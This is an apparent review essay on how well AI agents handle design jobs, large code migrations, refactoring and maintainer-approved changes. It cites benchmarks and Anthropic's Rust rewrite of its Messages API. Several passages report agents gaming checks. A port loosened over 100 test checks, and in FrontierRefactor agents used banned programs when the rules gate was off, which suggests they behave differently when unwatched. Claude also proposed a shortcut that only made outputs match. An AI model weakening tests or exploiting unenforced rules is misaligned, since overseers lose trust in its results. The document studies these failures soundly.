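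A designer quoted in Adobe Design's *Is design dead in the age of AI?* says that AI "fails blandly", while people's mistakes sometimes become the point of a design. Adobe sells design tools, and the remark is hard to test, but it matches these scores, which show competent execution of less distinctive ideas.

### A logo that failed at full size

Tests like these end with an image on a screen, but *I asked Claude to help me design a logo* (Pathak, 2026) describes a design meant for a physical outdoor sign. Khamosh Pathak, a technology writer with a diploma in interface design, needed the sign for his wife's dental practice in India while their designer was away. He gave Claude the practice's name in its finished lettering, a rough sketch of a tooth that incorporated a letter T, and a detailed prompt.

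The start went well. Claude offered four versions, and when the couple kept asking for longer roots or a different curve, it built them a tool with sliders so they could adjust the tooth themselves. After about an hour they had a logo and a convincing picture of the finished sign, which they sent to the sign-maker and the designer.

The lettering was too thin for a sign, and whenever Claude thickened it, the sharp corners that gave it character became round. Claude's instructions for the sign-maker had badly wrong dimensions. When the designer enlarged the logo, its outline was full of jagged edges that nobody had noticed at icon size. Two days of further prompts didn't smooth the curve at the top of the tooth. Pathak thought the result was good enough for Instagram but not for a sign four feet tall.

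The designer fixed everything in about an hour. She asked the technician what the sign needed, thickened the letters and adjusted their edges by hand, and traced a new tooth from anatomical drawings.

This is one person's experience, with a $20 subscription and a model, Fable 5, that Anthropic has since replaced. Pathak also gave Claude the sign-maker's requirements only after the design was finished, which would have caused trouble for a human designer too. But Claude's failure to draw a smooth tooth probably wasn't just bad luck. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) compared pictures that GPT-6 Astra drew by writing code with those of an older image generator. Astra won 92.0% of comparisons for designs and symbols, but only 6.0% for people and other organic subjects. A tooth-shaped logo needs both skills. Pathak would still use Claude to design a web page for the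 clinic.

### Revisions and files for the printer

Newer models have similar trouble with the later stages of a job. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 43 assignments in branding, packaging, advertising and similar work. After each version, a scripted client asks for changes, some of which require altering one thing and leaving everything else alone. Astra finished all 43. Claude finished 35 and ran past the one-hour limit per round on the other eight, though it had no image generator and had to draw with code.

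On the 28 main assignments that both agents finished, every submission passed the basic checks on its files, such as their number and format. A model judge that reviewed the content found at least one broken requirement in 11 of Astra's submissions and 5 of Claude's. In one packaging assignment, the client had asked for five products in the same style after it chose a direction. Once it chose, Claude delivered all five, while Astra delivered a revised sample of two. But the instructions for that round told the agents to apply only the latest change, so Astra's reading was defensible.

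An assignment to prepare a file for printing shows how hard design work is to score. The client wanted a print-ready PDF with a layer of white ink under the text on the back. Astra sent a file labelled "NOT-FOR-PRINT" and asked for approved source material. Claude exported a two-page PDF, and Pan and Wang confirmed that it defined white as a separate ink. Nobody checked whether the ink was in the right place or whether a printing firm would accept the file. Both agents noticed, as a careful designer should, that the client had described the text as light when it was dark in the artwork.

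Agents also did some narrow jobs well. Both retouched a photograph of a perfume bottle, and the judge found no violations. When a client asked them to move a mark to an occupied spot, both left it in place and explained why.

The counts of 11 and 5 are rough, because no professional designer reviewed the submissions and model judges can be inconsistent. In a separate trial, Pan and Wang had a model judge pairs of designs twice, reversing the order the second time. One unchanged design scored 59.1 the first time and 89.1 the second. The broken requirements are a reason to inspect an agent's revisions closely, but they don't give a reliable failure rate.

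### Deciding what to make

In *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (2026), Andy Budd, a designer turned investor, writes that "nobody needs more screens". He describes a job that consists largely of noticing problems, such as new users getting lost, and persuading colleagues that these matter more than the planned feature. *Fixation by Design*, in Harvard Design Magazine, makes the related point that designers often start with a badly defined problem and have to work out the right question before they can answer it.

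An agent that skips this step can produce something that looks finished before it is. The newsletter *AI isn't replacing designers* gives a first-hand account of junior designers using AI to make work that looks senior. About three weeks later, after release, real data breaks the layout and users do things the prototype never allowed for. The newsletter argues that the core of design is deciding what to build and for whom.

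Some people in the industry think the whole design process is changing. Jenny Wen, the lead designer for Claude at Anthropic, gave an interview titled "The design process is dead". Deocadiz (2026) replies in *AI Didn't Kill Design* that many product designers see guiding a product's direction as the main purpose of their job. Designers have an obvious interest in believing that AI can't do the part of their work that matters, but the tests do leave out decisions about what a product should offer. When Huang and colleagues had agents design a burger app, for example, someone had already decided that customers should be able to choose how spicy their burger is.

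The closest test so far is another part of Pan and Wang's study, in which agents interviewed simulated clients about each of 40 jobs, such as retouching hotel photographs or making a poster for a ski opening. The client revealed each requirement only if the agent asked about it, and gave at most eight replies. On average the agents obtained more than 98% of the required information. Astra succeeded in 36 of the 39 interviews that the researchers could score for both agents, and Claude in 34.

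So agents can find out what a client wants, at least when the client knows. Pan and Wang fixed the list of requirements in advance, so an agent got no credit for realising that the hotel needed a better booking page more than better photographs. It is also unclear how often human designers do this. Budd says in the Smashing Magazine article that many designers are good at seeing what is wrong, but fewer can decide what should happen instead, and he expects AI to expose the difference. A prototype now takes an afternoon, so a designer who claims to have a better idea has less excuse for not building it.

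## Whether a large code change can be checked without a complete test suite

Few programs have a test suite as thorough as Bun's. For agents to rewrite the others safely, there has to be another way to check that the new version behaves like the old one. In 2026 Anthropic compared the old and new versions of the service that connects customers to Claude by running both on live traffic.

### When checking is easier than writing

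Solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking the solution takes a minute or two. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) calls this difference the "generator–verifier gap" and argues that many ambitious projects with Claude have relied on it. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and a good test suite can check a rewritten program. An agent that makes many mistakes can still finish such a job, because it finds out about each mistake and can try again.

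If this is right, agents should do well on thoroughly tested programs, and the remaining mistakes should be in behaviour the tests don't cover. That is what happened with Bun, whose 19 known regressions were found only after the new version had passed every test. Agents should also have more trouble with live systems, because users come to rely on quirks that nobody has tested or written down. An agent can quickly produce a plausible new version of such a system, but the developers have no easy way to find its mistakes.

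Checking a large code change with a full test suite differs only in degree from checking it without one, because no check of a large program is complete. A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no general procedure can decide whether two given programs always behave alike. In practice, developers compare the old and new versions on a sample of inputs and hope the sample reveals any differences.

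An agent also has to use the check. The agents that Hong and colleagues tested could compare their migrations with the original programs, but nearly all the migrations failed.

### A first version in a week

An API is the interface through which one program uses another. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send text to the company's Messages API and get Claude's replies back. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic built the API in Python in 2023, when the API did little more than pass requests along.

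By late 2025 the API had to inspect each request, convert it into a form the model can read, split it into tokens and run safety classifiers on it. It then had to sort the model's output into text, reasoning and requests to use tools. Python added overhead at every step, and traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026.

When an engineer proposed a move to Go or Rust in 2024, a colleague refused. The team first tried the usual cautious approach of replacing only a slow part, using Rust to interpret the model's output and Python for everything else. This reduced processor use by 8% to 10%, but data had to cross between the two languages three times for every token, and the team decided the saving wasn't worth the added complexity. Toub accepted similar connections between old and new code at GitHub but went on to replace the whole program.

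Anthropic eventually did the same, because writing code had come to take so much less work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In about a week, it wrote a first version of the API's core request path, the steps a request goes through on its way to the model and back. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that getting that code ready for customers took months.

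### Why 700 tests were not enough

The team began with about 700 integration tests, which run several parts of a program together. These tests depended on the Python code, so they had to be ported too. When the team inspected the ported tests, it found more than 100 places where the port had loosened a check. Any migration that changes a program and its tests together runs this serious risk, because a broken program can pass a weakened test. Sumner avoided it at Bun because the tests were in a third language and didn't have to change.

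The tests also covered too little. Twenty features that can each be on or off would give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one second each, testing them all for a single model would take 12 days. A hundred machines could cut that to about three hours, and few faults depend on all 20 settings at once. It was harder to know what customers actually put in their requests.

In April the Rust version passed about 98% of the tests, but on live traffic the input it prepared for the model matched the Python version's only about a quarter of the time. One cause was that Python replaced emoji and some other characters with codes, while Rust left them unchanged. Claude accepts almost any text, so a difference of a few bytes causes no error message, but it can change the reply.

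The two figures are compatible because each test counts once, however rare the situation it covers, while a single fault in handling a common character can affect a large share of live requests. The Rust version may therefore have had only a few serious faults in April, but most requests ran into them, and the tests had missed them.

### Comparing the two versions on live traffic

Techkoll's *Anthropic flyttade Messages API till Rust och minskade CPU-användningen* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives three reasons why it was difficult to compare the Python and Rust versions of Anthropic's Messages API. Developers kept changing the Python version during the migration. Claude can answer the same question in different ways, so different replies do not necessarily indicate a fault. Anthropic also could not read its customers' requests to see where the versions diverged.

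The team used a technique called shadowing, in which a new system processes copies of the requests that the old one is handling. Each version prepared the request separately, and a program compared the two results. The model then ran only once and both versions processed the same output, so any remaining difference came from the code, not from variation in Claude's output. Running the model once also kept customers from being charged twice or using up their limits twice as fast.

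To keep requests private, the program recorded only the processing step where each difference appeared, its position in the text and its length. The same fault tends to produce the same pattern in these records. For example, Python's usual notation writes a smiling-face emoji as the 12 characters `\ud83d\ude00`, whereas the emoji itself takes up four bytes. If the Rust version wrote the emoji itself, its text would be eight bytes shorter at each such emoji, whatever the conversation was about. The team could therefore sort the differences by fault without reading any messages.

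### From a difference to an approved fix

Every 10 to 30 minutes, a program grouped the recorded differences by type. When it found a new type, it alerted a coordinating Claude agent, which assigned another agent to investigate and opened a Slack thread where engineers could follow along.

The investigating agent worked in an isolated environment. It guessed the cause, wrote a request that produced the same difference, and changed the Rust code until the two versions agreed. Comparing the prepared inputs didn't require running the model, so each try took less than a second. An engineer then reviewed the fix. If it passed, the team ran it on live traffic to see whether that type of difference disappeared. The live test was necessary because an agent can reproduce a difference for the wrong reason and fix something that only looks like the original fault.

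In mid-May, one of the largest remaining differences was that the Rust version's instructions to the model lacked the description of the web search tool. Claude proposed copying the description into a file for the Rust version to read. This made the outputs match, but an engineer rejected the fix because the description came from an internal service that the Rust version would have to call before release. The team would soon have discarded the file.

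The team kept notes, which later agents could read, on why it rejected such fixes and what the agent should have done. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which an engineer edited. One rule told agents to copy the Python version's behaviour exactly instead of guessing. Claude then searched the existing Rust code for places that broke this rule and found seven more. Because the Python version kept changing, the team also added an automatic check that requires anyone who changes it to address the Rust version too.

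Anthropic moved general traffic to the Rust version in September without taking the API offline or pausing work on new features. The company reports that each request now uses about 70% less processor time. The median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 20% on requests from Claude Code customers.

This is good evidence that a team can build a check where its tests are incomplete, and that agents can then do most of the diagnosis and repair. It also supports the view that checking now limits how fast this work goes, since the first version took a week and the comparison was still revealing faults months later. But the evidence is one company's account of its own product, and engineers reviewed the agents' fixes throughout.

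Many teams could not use this method because it needs an old system that is still running, plenty of traffic, and requests that are safe to process twice. In a hospital's booking system, the copied requests would create duplicate appointments unless someone prevented it. Bun's developers could not have compared versions centrally this way, because Bun runs on its users' own machines.

### FrontierRefactor's three gates

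The API migration was meant to make a working program cheaper to run without changing its behaviour. *FRONTIERREFACTOR* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements. Its October results cover 60 tasks of four sizes: single short routines, modules, packages (libraries that other programs use) and whole repositories. Half of the tasks required the agent to speed up code in its existing language, and the other half required it to rewrite the code in Rust or Go. Six models attempted each task three times, for 1,080 runs in total. The agents could see the code and a description of its interface, but not the tests or the workloads used for timing.

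Each submission has to pass three gates. The first enforces the rules, which ban unauthorised libraries and tricks such as saving answers from one timing run to the next. The second compares the new code with the original on every hidden check and gives no credit for a partial match. The third measures speed. If *T*ₒₗₔ(*d*) and *T*ₙₑw(*d*) are the times that the old and new versions take on workload *d*, the speedup is

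r = min over all *d* of *T*ₒₗₔ(*d*) / *T*ₙₑw(*d*)

The formula uses the speedup on the worst workload, not the average speedup. Suppose a new parser is three times as fast on small files, twice as fast on medium ones and 1.05 times as fast on large ones. Its score is 1.05. The score also has to beat a threshold that allows for random variation in running time, which the researchers set by timing the original code against itself. The threshold is typically about 1.07, so this parser would fail.

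DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 40.0% of single attempts, the highest rate, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 34.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 30.6%. DeepSeek succeeded on all three attempts at 31.7% of the tasks, and the other models did so on 16.7% or fewer. Solutions by human experts passed every gate on every task, which proves the tasks are possible but not that an engineer would usually succeed on the first try.

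Of the 1,080 runs, 329 succeeded and 306 changed the program's behaviour. In the remaining 445, the agent preserved the behaviour but achieved no measurable speedup, and in 208 of those it made the code slower. One version of an image parser took about 30 times as long as the original. A team that relied only on the behavioural checks would have approved all 445.

The first gate matters too. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, Opus 5's apparent success rate rose from 34.4% to 67.9% because agents handed the hard work to banned programs. But they report no violations in the main runs, when the gate was on, and both results can be right only if agents behave differently when the rules aren't enforced.

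### Why packages were harder to translate than modules

The table gives Wang and colleagues' average results for all six models. "Same language" means speeding up the existing code, and "new language" means rewriting it in Rust or Go.

| Size of task | Median lines of code | Same behaviour: same language | Same behaviour: new language | Also faster: same language | Also faster: new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
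| Short routine | 48 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 8.0% | 43.2% |
| Module | 186 | 87.5% | 65.0% | 18.8% | 49.4% |
| Package | 1,420 | 86.5% | 32.6% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Repository | 14,280 | 95.4% | 74.1% | 32.4% | 74.1% |

Agents that stayed in the same language usually kept the program working but rarely made it faster. Agents that changed languages broke more programs, but about three quarters of the translations that worked were also faster, largely because compiled Rust and Go run faster than Python and JavaScript. An agent could get this speedup without finding out why the old program was slow.

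Translations passed the behavioural checks in 65.0% of runs on modules, 32.6% on packages and 74.1% on whole repositories. The repository figure is unreliable because only three repositories needed translating, but it suggests that the number of lines isn't the main reason translations fail. In the repository tasks, the agent had to preserve only what a user sees on the command line and in the output files. A package may offer other programs dozens of functions, each with its own rules for odd inputs and errors, so a small package can have more behaviour to preserve than a large command-line tool.

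The 32.6% is also an average across strong and weak models. Opus 5 preserved the behaviour in 36 of its 45 runs on packages. Of the 45 runs, 21 kept the original language and 24 were translations, so even if all 21 succeeded, at least 15 of the translations did too. That is nearly twice the average rate, although even Opus 5 may have broken more than a third of the packages it translated.

Many failures were narrow. In one package task, an agent sped up code for handling network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, but got some obscure rules wrong. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger migrations.

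### Whether timing results help agents

Agents in this test could time their own code, and they did so in 58.1% of runs. They succeeded in 32.1% of those runs and 28.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One of GPT-6 Astra's runs shows how a timing test can mislead. Astra was speeding up a program that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. On a test Astra wrote, with 10,000 entries held in memory, the time fell from 1.54 seconds to about 15 milliseconds, roughly a hundredfold speedup. The test left out reading real files, which the hidden workloads also involved. On the hidden workloads, the speedup was 1.146 times, just below the threshold of 1.157 for that run.

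Careful measurement looks more useful than longer reasoning. Agents succeeded in 42.6% of the runs in which they repeated their timing tests at least ten times, compared with 21.5% of the other runs. DeepSeek repeated its tests this often in 70.6% of its runs, compared with an average of 42.4%, so part of the difference may come from other strengths of that model. At higher effort settings, Opus 5 and Astra used up to 14.3 times as many reasoning tokens, but their success rates did not consistently rise.

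Wang and colleagues then tried giving the agent timing results. Astra attempted 25 of the tasks and succeeded on four (16%). It then had two more rounds to improve its work under each of three conditions: with no new information, with a measure of how much faster or slower its code was, and with timing results that accounted for random variation. The researchers used separate workloads for the feedback and the final score, so Astra couldn't succeed just by tuning its code to the feedback workloads.

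| Information between rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Speedup only | 16.0% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| Speedup and random variation | 16.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

The results support a much weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that timing feedback resolves the agents' blind spot. Astra's success rate rose from 16.0% to 40.0% when it learned its speedup, a gain of six tasks that is unlikely to be chance. But the rate rose to 32.0% when Astra simply tried again, so retrying accounts for four of the six tasks, and the other two could be luck. The more detailed feedback also led to one fewer success than no feedback at all, which would be surprising if timing information were what Astra had lacked.

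The experiment is better evidence that agents stop too early, as they did in Hong and colleagues' tests. It may also indicate what kind of feedback agents need. A speedup of 0.95 shows that the code is too slow, but not which part is responsible. Anthropic's comparison identified the step where two versions diverged, and the agent could then test each idea in under a second. Sumner's agents had the names of the failing tests. Nobody has compared these kinds of feedback directly, but a check that helps locate the fault probably helps an agent more than a score does.

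### What the checks leave out

A comparison on live traffic covers only the requests that customers send while it runs. If a million randomly chosen requests all match, we can be 95% confident that the rate of mismatches is below about three in a million. A service with a hundred million requests a day could still get about 300 wrong every day. Seasonal requests, such as those for a yearly tax report, might not appear during the comparison. Attackers also look for unusual inputs, so a fault that ordinary customers almost never encounter can still be dangerous.

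Agents that search for faults, like the six that Hong and colleagues used, can test some cases that normal traffic misses, because they invent inputs that no customer has sent. Weeks of normal traffic might never reveal a fault like the extra space that misdirected uploads to ChartMuseum. Fault-searching agents and tests on normal traffic would work well together, though neither can prove that no faults remain.

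Both methods also treat the old program as correct. That suits a faithful port, but the new version must then reproduce the old one's bugs. Neither method can check behaviour that is meant to be new, so for a new feature or a redesign, someone has to decide what the right behaviour is before anyone can check it.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the code is worth keeping. Claude's shortcut for the web search tool passed the comparison and was rejected only because an engineer knew what the release would require.

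## Whether agents choose the right change and write code maintainers accept

Maintainers often reject working code, as Anthropic's engineer did with Claude's shortcut. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. Agents also do far better when someone has already chosen a change and described it in detail than when they have to choose it themselves.

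### One hundred refactorings, with and without instructions

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings, which are changes that improve the structure of code without changing its behaviour. The refactorings averaged 91.5 files and 2,605 changed lines, and developers had already made all of them in public projects.

Each agent attempted the tasks in two forms. With full instructions, it received about 1,900 characters describing the refactoring and the reasons for it. In the open form, it received about 38 characters naming only an area to improve, such as a project's internal organisation and naming, and had to work out which changes to make.

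To measure agreement with the developers' choice, the researchers had a model write rules that search code for particular patterns. In one project, the developers had replaced a general function for reading stored data with a separate function for each kind of data. One rule checks that the old calls are gone, and another checks that calls in the new style exist, even if the agent has given the functions different names. Tasks have 81 rules on average, and the score for each attempt is

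A = P × (rules satisfied / all rules)

P is 1 if the project's test results are no worse than they were for the original code and the developers' version, and 0 otherwise. A refactoring that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75%, or 0 if it breaks the tests. An agent that changes nothing also scores 0, because the researchers kept only rules that the original code fails.

GPT-5.2 scored highest on both forms, with 69.6% when it had full instructions and 7.9% when it had to find the change itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.1% with full instructions. It satisfied about two thirds of the rules but broke the tests in more than half of the tasks, partly because it ran search-and-replace commands across whole repositories without checking each match. GPT-5.2 made more targeted edits but cost more.

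On the open tasks, GPT-5.2's score rose from 7.9% to 15.1% when it wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session. The score rose to 20.6% when GPT-5.2 wrote several plans and another model, which had seen the full instructions, picked the one closest to the developers' refactoring. GPT-5.2 can carry out most of a refactoring once it has the details, so even the best of its plans must usually have differed a good deal from what the developers did.

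There are many reasonable ways to reorganise a program, but the agent got credit only for the one the developers chose, so a score of 7.9% doesn't mean that 92% of its ideas were bad. No human attempted the tasks from the same 38 characters, and a programmer new to the project would probably have scored well below 100% too.

The agents' code is better evidence of poor judgment. Thillen and colleagues' conference poster describes one agent that was asked to improve a project's organisation and naming but only corrected misspelled class names. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, or worked on a different part of the system. A reviewer could see that these attempts fell short without knowing what the developers had chosen.

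How well current models would do on *CodeTaste* is unknown. In November 2026, LogicStar's leaderboard still listed only the five models from the original study, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed its tests

Human reviewers can recognise good solutions that a fixed set of rules would miss because nobody expected them. METR paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

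The maintainers approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or passed the tests without solving the reported problem. Newer Claude models had fewer serious faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than both.

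METR also estimated how long a repair can take a person before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes if it meant satisfying a maintainer. Both estimates are rough because few tasks in the benchmark take a person more than an hour.

METR does not regard these rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually read the review and revise the code. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human repairs, although they rated these repairs about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. A contributor could therefore probably fix the problems behind many rejections in one more round. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which many projects would not do.

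Merge rates in real projects are harder to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged a smaller share of pull requests made with Claude Code than of those the same developers wrote themselves. But in another study it cites, the most common reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests included duplicated work and unfinished reviews, neither of which shows that the code was bad.

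A merge does not prove that the code was good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. When the researchers timed 30 merged changes, 18 met their standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the merged changes, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the original code, so they could not have shown the maintainer that anything had improved.

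### FrontierCode and the requirements nobody states

Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers marked some criteria as blocking, meaning that they would refuse to merge a change that failed them. The other criteria cover matters such as readability. The score is

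S = B × (Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

B is 1 if the change meets every blocking criterion and 0 otherwise. For each criterion *i*, *c* is 1 if the change meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight the maintainer gave that criterion. A change that fails one blocking criterion therefore scores zero, even if it meets all the others.

Several of the checks address weaknesses in other benchmarks. The program runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail. This would expose tests like the 17 in the performance study. The program also limits which files an agent may change and how much it may add. If a correct solution uses a function name that the hidden tests don't expect, a model adapts the tests to fit the solution.

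In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. Some warnings run to several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so Claude's solution scored zero. That seems harsh for a fault that one review comment could fix, but a careful maintainer would want to catch it.

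Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. Suppose a user reports that an address book loses accented letters when importing contacts from a file, and the code that imports them from a phone has the same mistake. A thorough agent would fix both. The agent in the Kubernetes test that corrected only one of two sorting routines would fail such a criterion.

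The table gives Cognition's results for eight models, each at its best effort setting.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
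| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of the eight models grew from less than 11 points on version 1.1 to nearly 28 on version 2.0, because the two leaders' scores fell much less than the others'. The leaders may have held up better because they are more thorough, but Cognition made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each change widened the gap.

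The share of Opus 5.5's work that a maintainer would merge could also be higher than its 45.5% score. No solution can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of its attempts must have met every blocking criterion. If those attempts scored 85% on average, about 54% of all its attempts were good enough to merge.

Cognition has a reason to design a test that favours SWE-2, its own model. The company's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1's score at a much lower price. However, SWE-2 fell from third among these eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, which is evidence against favouritism. Its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, barely changed (5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0), so the gains from that training weren't specific to version 1.1.

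Outsiders still cannot verify much of this. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page is labeled "Not enough info". There are also no scores for human programmers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found cases that the original overlooked. Some code that maintainers accepted might therefore fail this test.

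Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*, a separate test, also found that agents leave details unfinished. Most models kept all the tests passing in 65% to 75% of refactoring tasks, but met all the required quality criteria in from under 35% to 55% of them. Agents often moved code into a shared module without deleting the old copy, so the next person to fix a bug in that code would have to know there were two copies.

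### Building on an agent's code later

Maintainers are strict about such details because they will have to change the code again. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ tasks to test whether agents leave code that is easy to extend. In one, the agent is given a function that adds two numbers and must make it work for more and more numeric types. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup, 17 produced a separate copy of the function for each type. All the copies gave correct answers, but the researchers counted this as a failure because a single general definition would have handled every type, including future ones.

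Many maintainers would accept four copies of a one-line function, so that example is weak evidence by itself. Across all the tasks, 64 of 483 attempts passed every test but failed on structure, which is just over a quarter of the attempts that passed the tests. The agents had the most trouble with tasks that required keeping parts of a program independent of one another.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agent-written code makes later changes harder. They removed the contents of working functions from existing projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the projects' existing tests. Each agent then attempted a further change twice, starting once from the developers' functions and once from its own.

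The agents did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7. Common measures of complexity did not explain the difference, but small changes in how the code handled bad input helped predict it. For example, a developer's function might stop with an error if a value was missing, while an agent's version substituted an empty value and continued. But the researchers could trace only about a fifth of the failures on agent-written code to such differences.

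Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, seem to disagree. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes, starting from either the developers' code for the earlier changes or the agents' own. In the table, an attempt counts as a success only if it completes the new change and passes all tests for the earlier ones.

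| Condition of the agent's own earlier code | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When their earlier changes had passed the tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. Nearly all the harm came from earlier changes that had failed. The 1.9% is low partly because an agent that inherited a failing test counted as successful only if it also fixed that failure, which nobody had asked it to do. But agents also completed the new change 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from faulty code.

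In 28% of the faulty cases, the agent had not produced a valid change in the previous step. Nobody reviewed any of the work between steps. A team that reviews its agents' changes would catch many of these failures before anyone built on them, so the overall drop of 14 points is probably larger than such a team would see.

The size of the changes may explain part of the remaining conflict over code that passes its tests. The projects that Pan and colleagues used had a median of only 1,744 lines of Python, and a typical change altered 17 lines in one file. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactorings. Agent-written code may therefore add little difficulty to small repairs but more to large changes. In both studies, though, an agent did the later work, so neither result shows whether people find the code harder to maintain.

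### Whether a team can write its preferences down

Many of these failures seem to come from missing information, which a team can easily supply in a file that coding agents read before they start work. Many projects now keep such a file, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It can cover how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and what a finished change must include.

Agents follow much of this advice. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in such files with 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 projects. The agents obeyed more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

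A written rule can help an agent meet a requirement that its task leaves out. The contribution guide for Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages, requires contributors to record each code change in a changelog. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a Jinja task that did not mention this rule. The agent's code passed all 171 functional checks, and it updated the tests and documentation, but it did not add a changelog entry.

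He and colleagues then built a system that collects such rules from a project's documents and code and gives them to the agent. It raised compliance with contribution requirements by 32% to 45%, depending on the model. These are relative gains, so an agent that met 40% of the requirements without the system would meet 53% to 58% with it. The agents also solved slightly more tasks, but that could have been due to chance.

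The gap between 7.9% and 69.6% in the test by Thillen and colleagues is even stronger evidence that instructions help. But a model wrote those instructions by studying the refactoring the developers had already finished. A team that can describe a change in that much detail has already decided what to do, which is the part the agent got wrong.

Teams also don't know all their preferences in advance. A team probably wouldn't think to write a rule about multi-line warnings until someone handled one badly. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's written testing and style guidelines, but agents still fail the maintainers' criteria. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), human contributors learn a project's norms through review. Anthropic's API team likewise drew its rules from review comments on its agents' mistakes.

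Some of the missing knowledge exists only in people's heads. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says that people find out why code looks the way it does by asking whoever wrote it, but "the model has no way to ask". Some teams in that study set their agents to pause when they need such knowledge, which works only if the agent detects that something is missing. In a case described in *PRAXIS* (2026), an agent that lacked an unwritten rule about how parts of a program interact submitted its work with full confidence and failed every test.

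Agents can also easily miss rules that old code doesn't state explicitly. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old business system to new technology. It carried over the explicit checks but lost a rule that prevented users from deleting certain built-in codes, because that rule depended on a value loaded from the database at startup.

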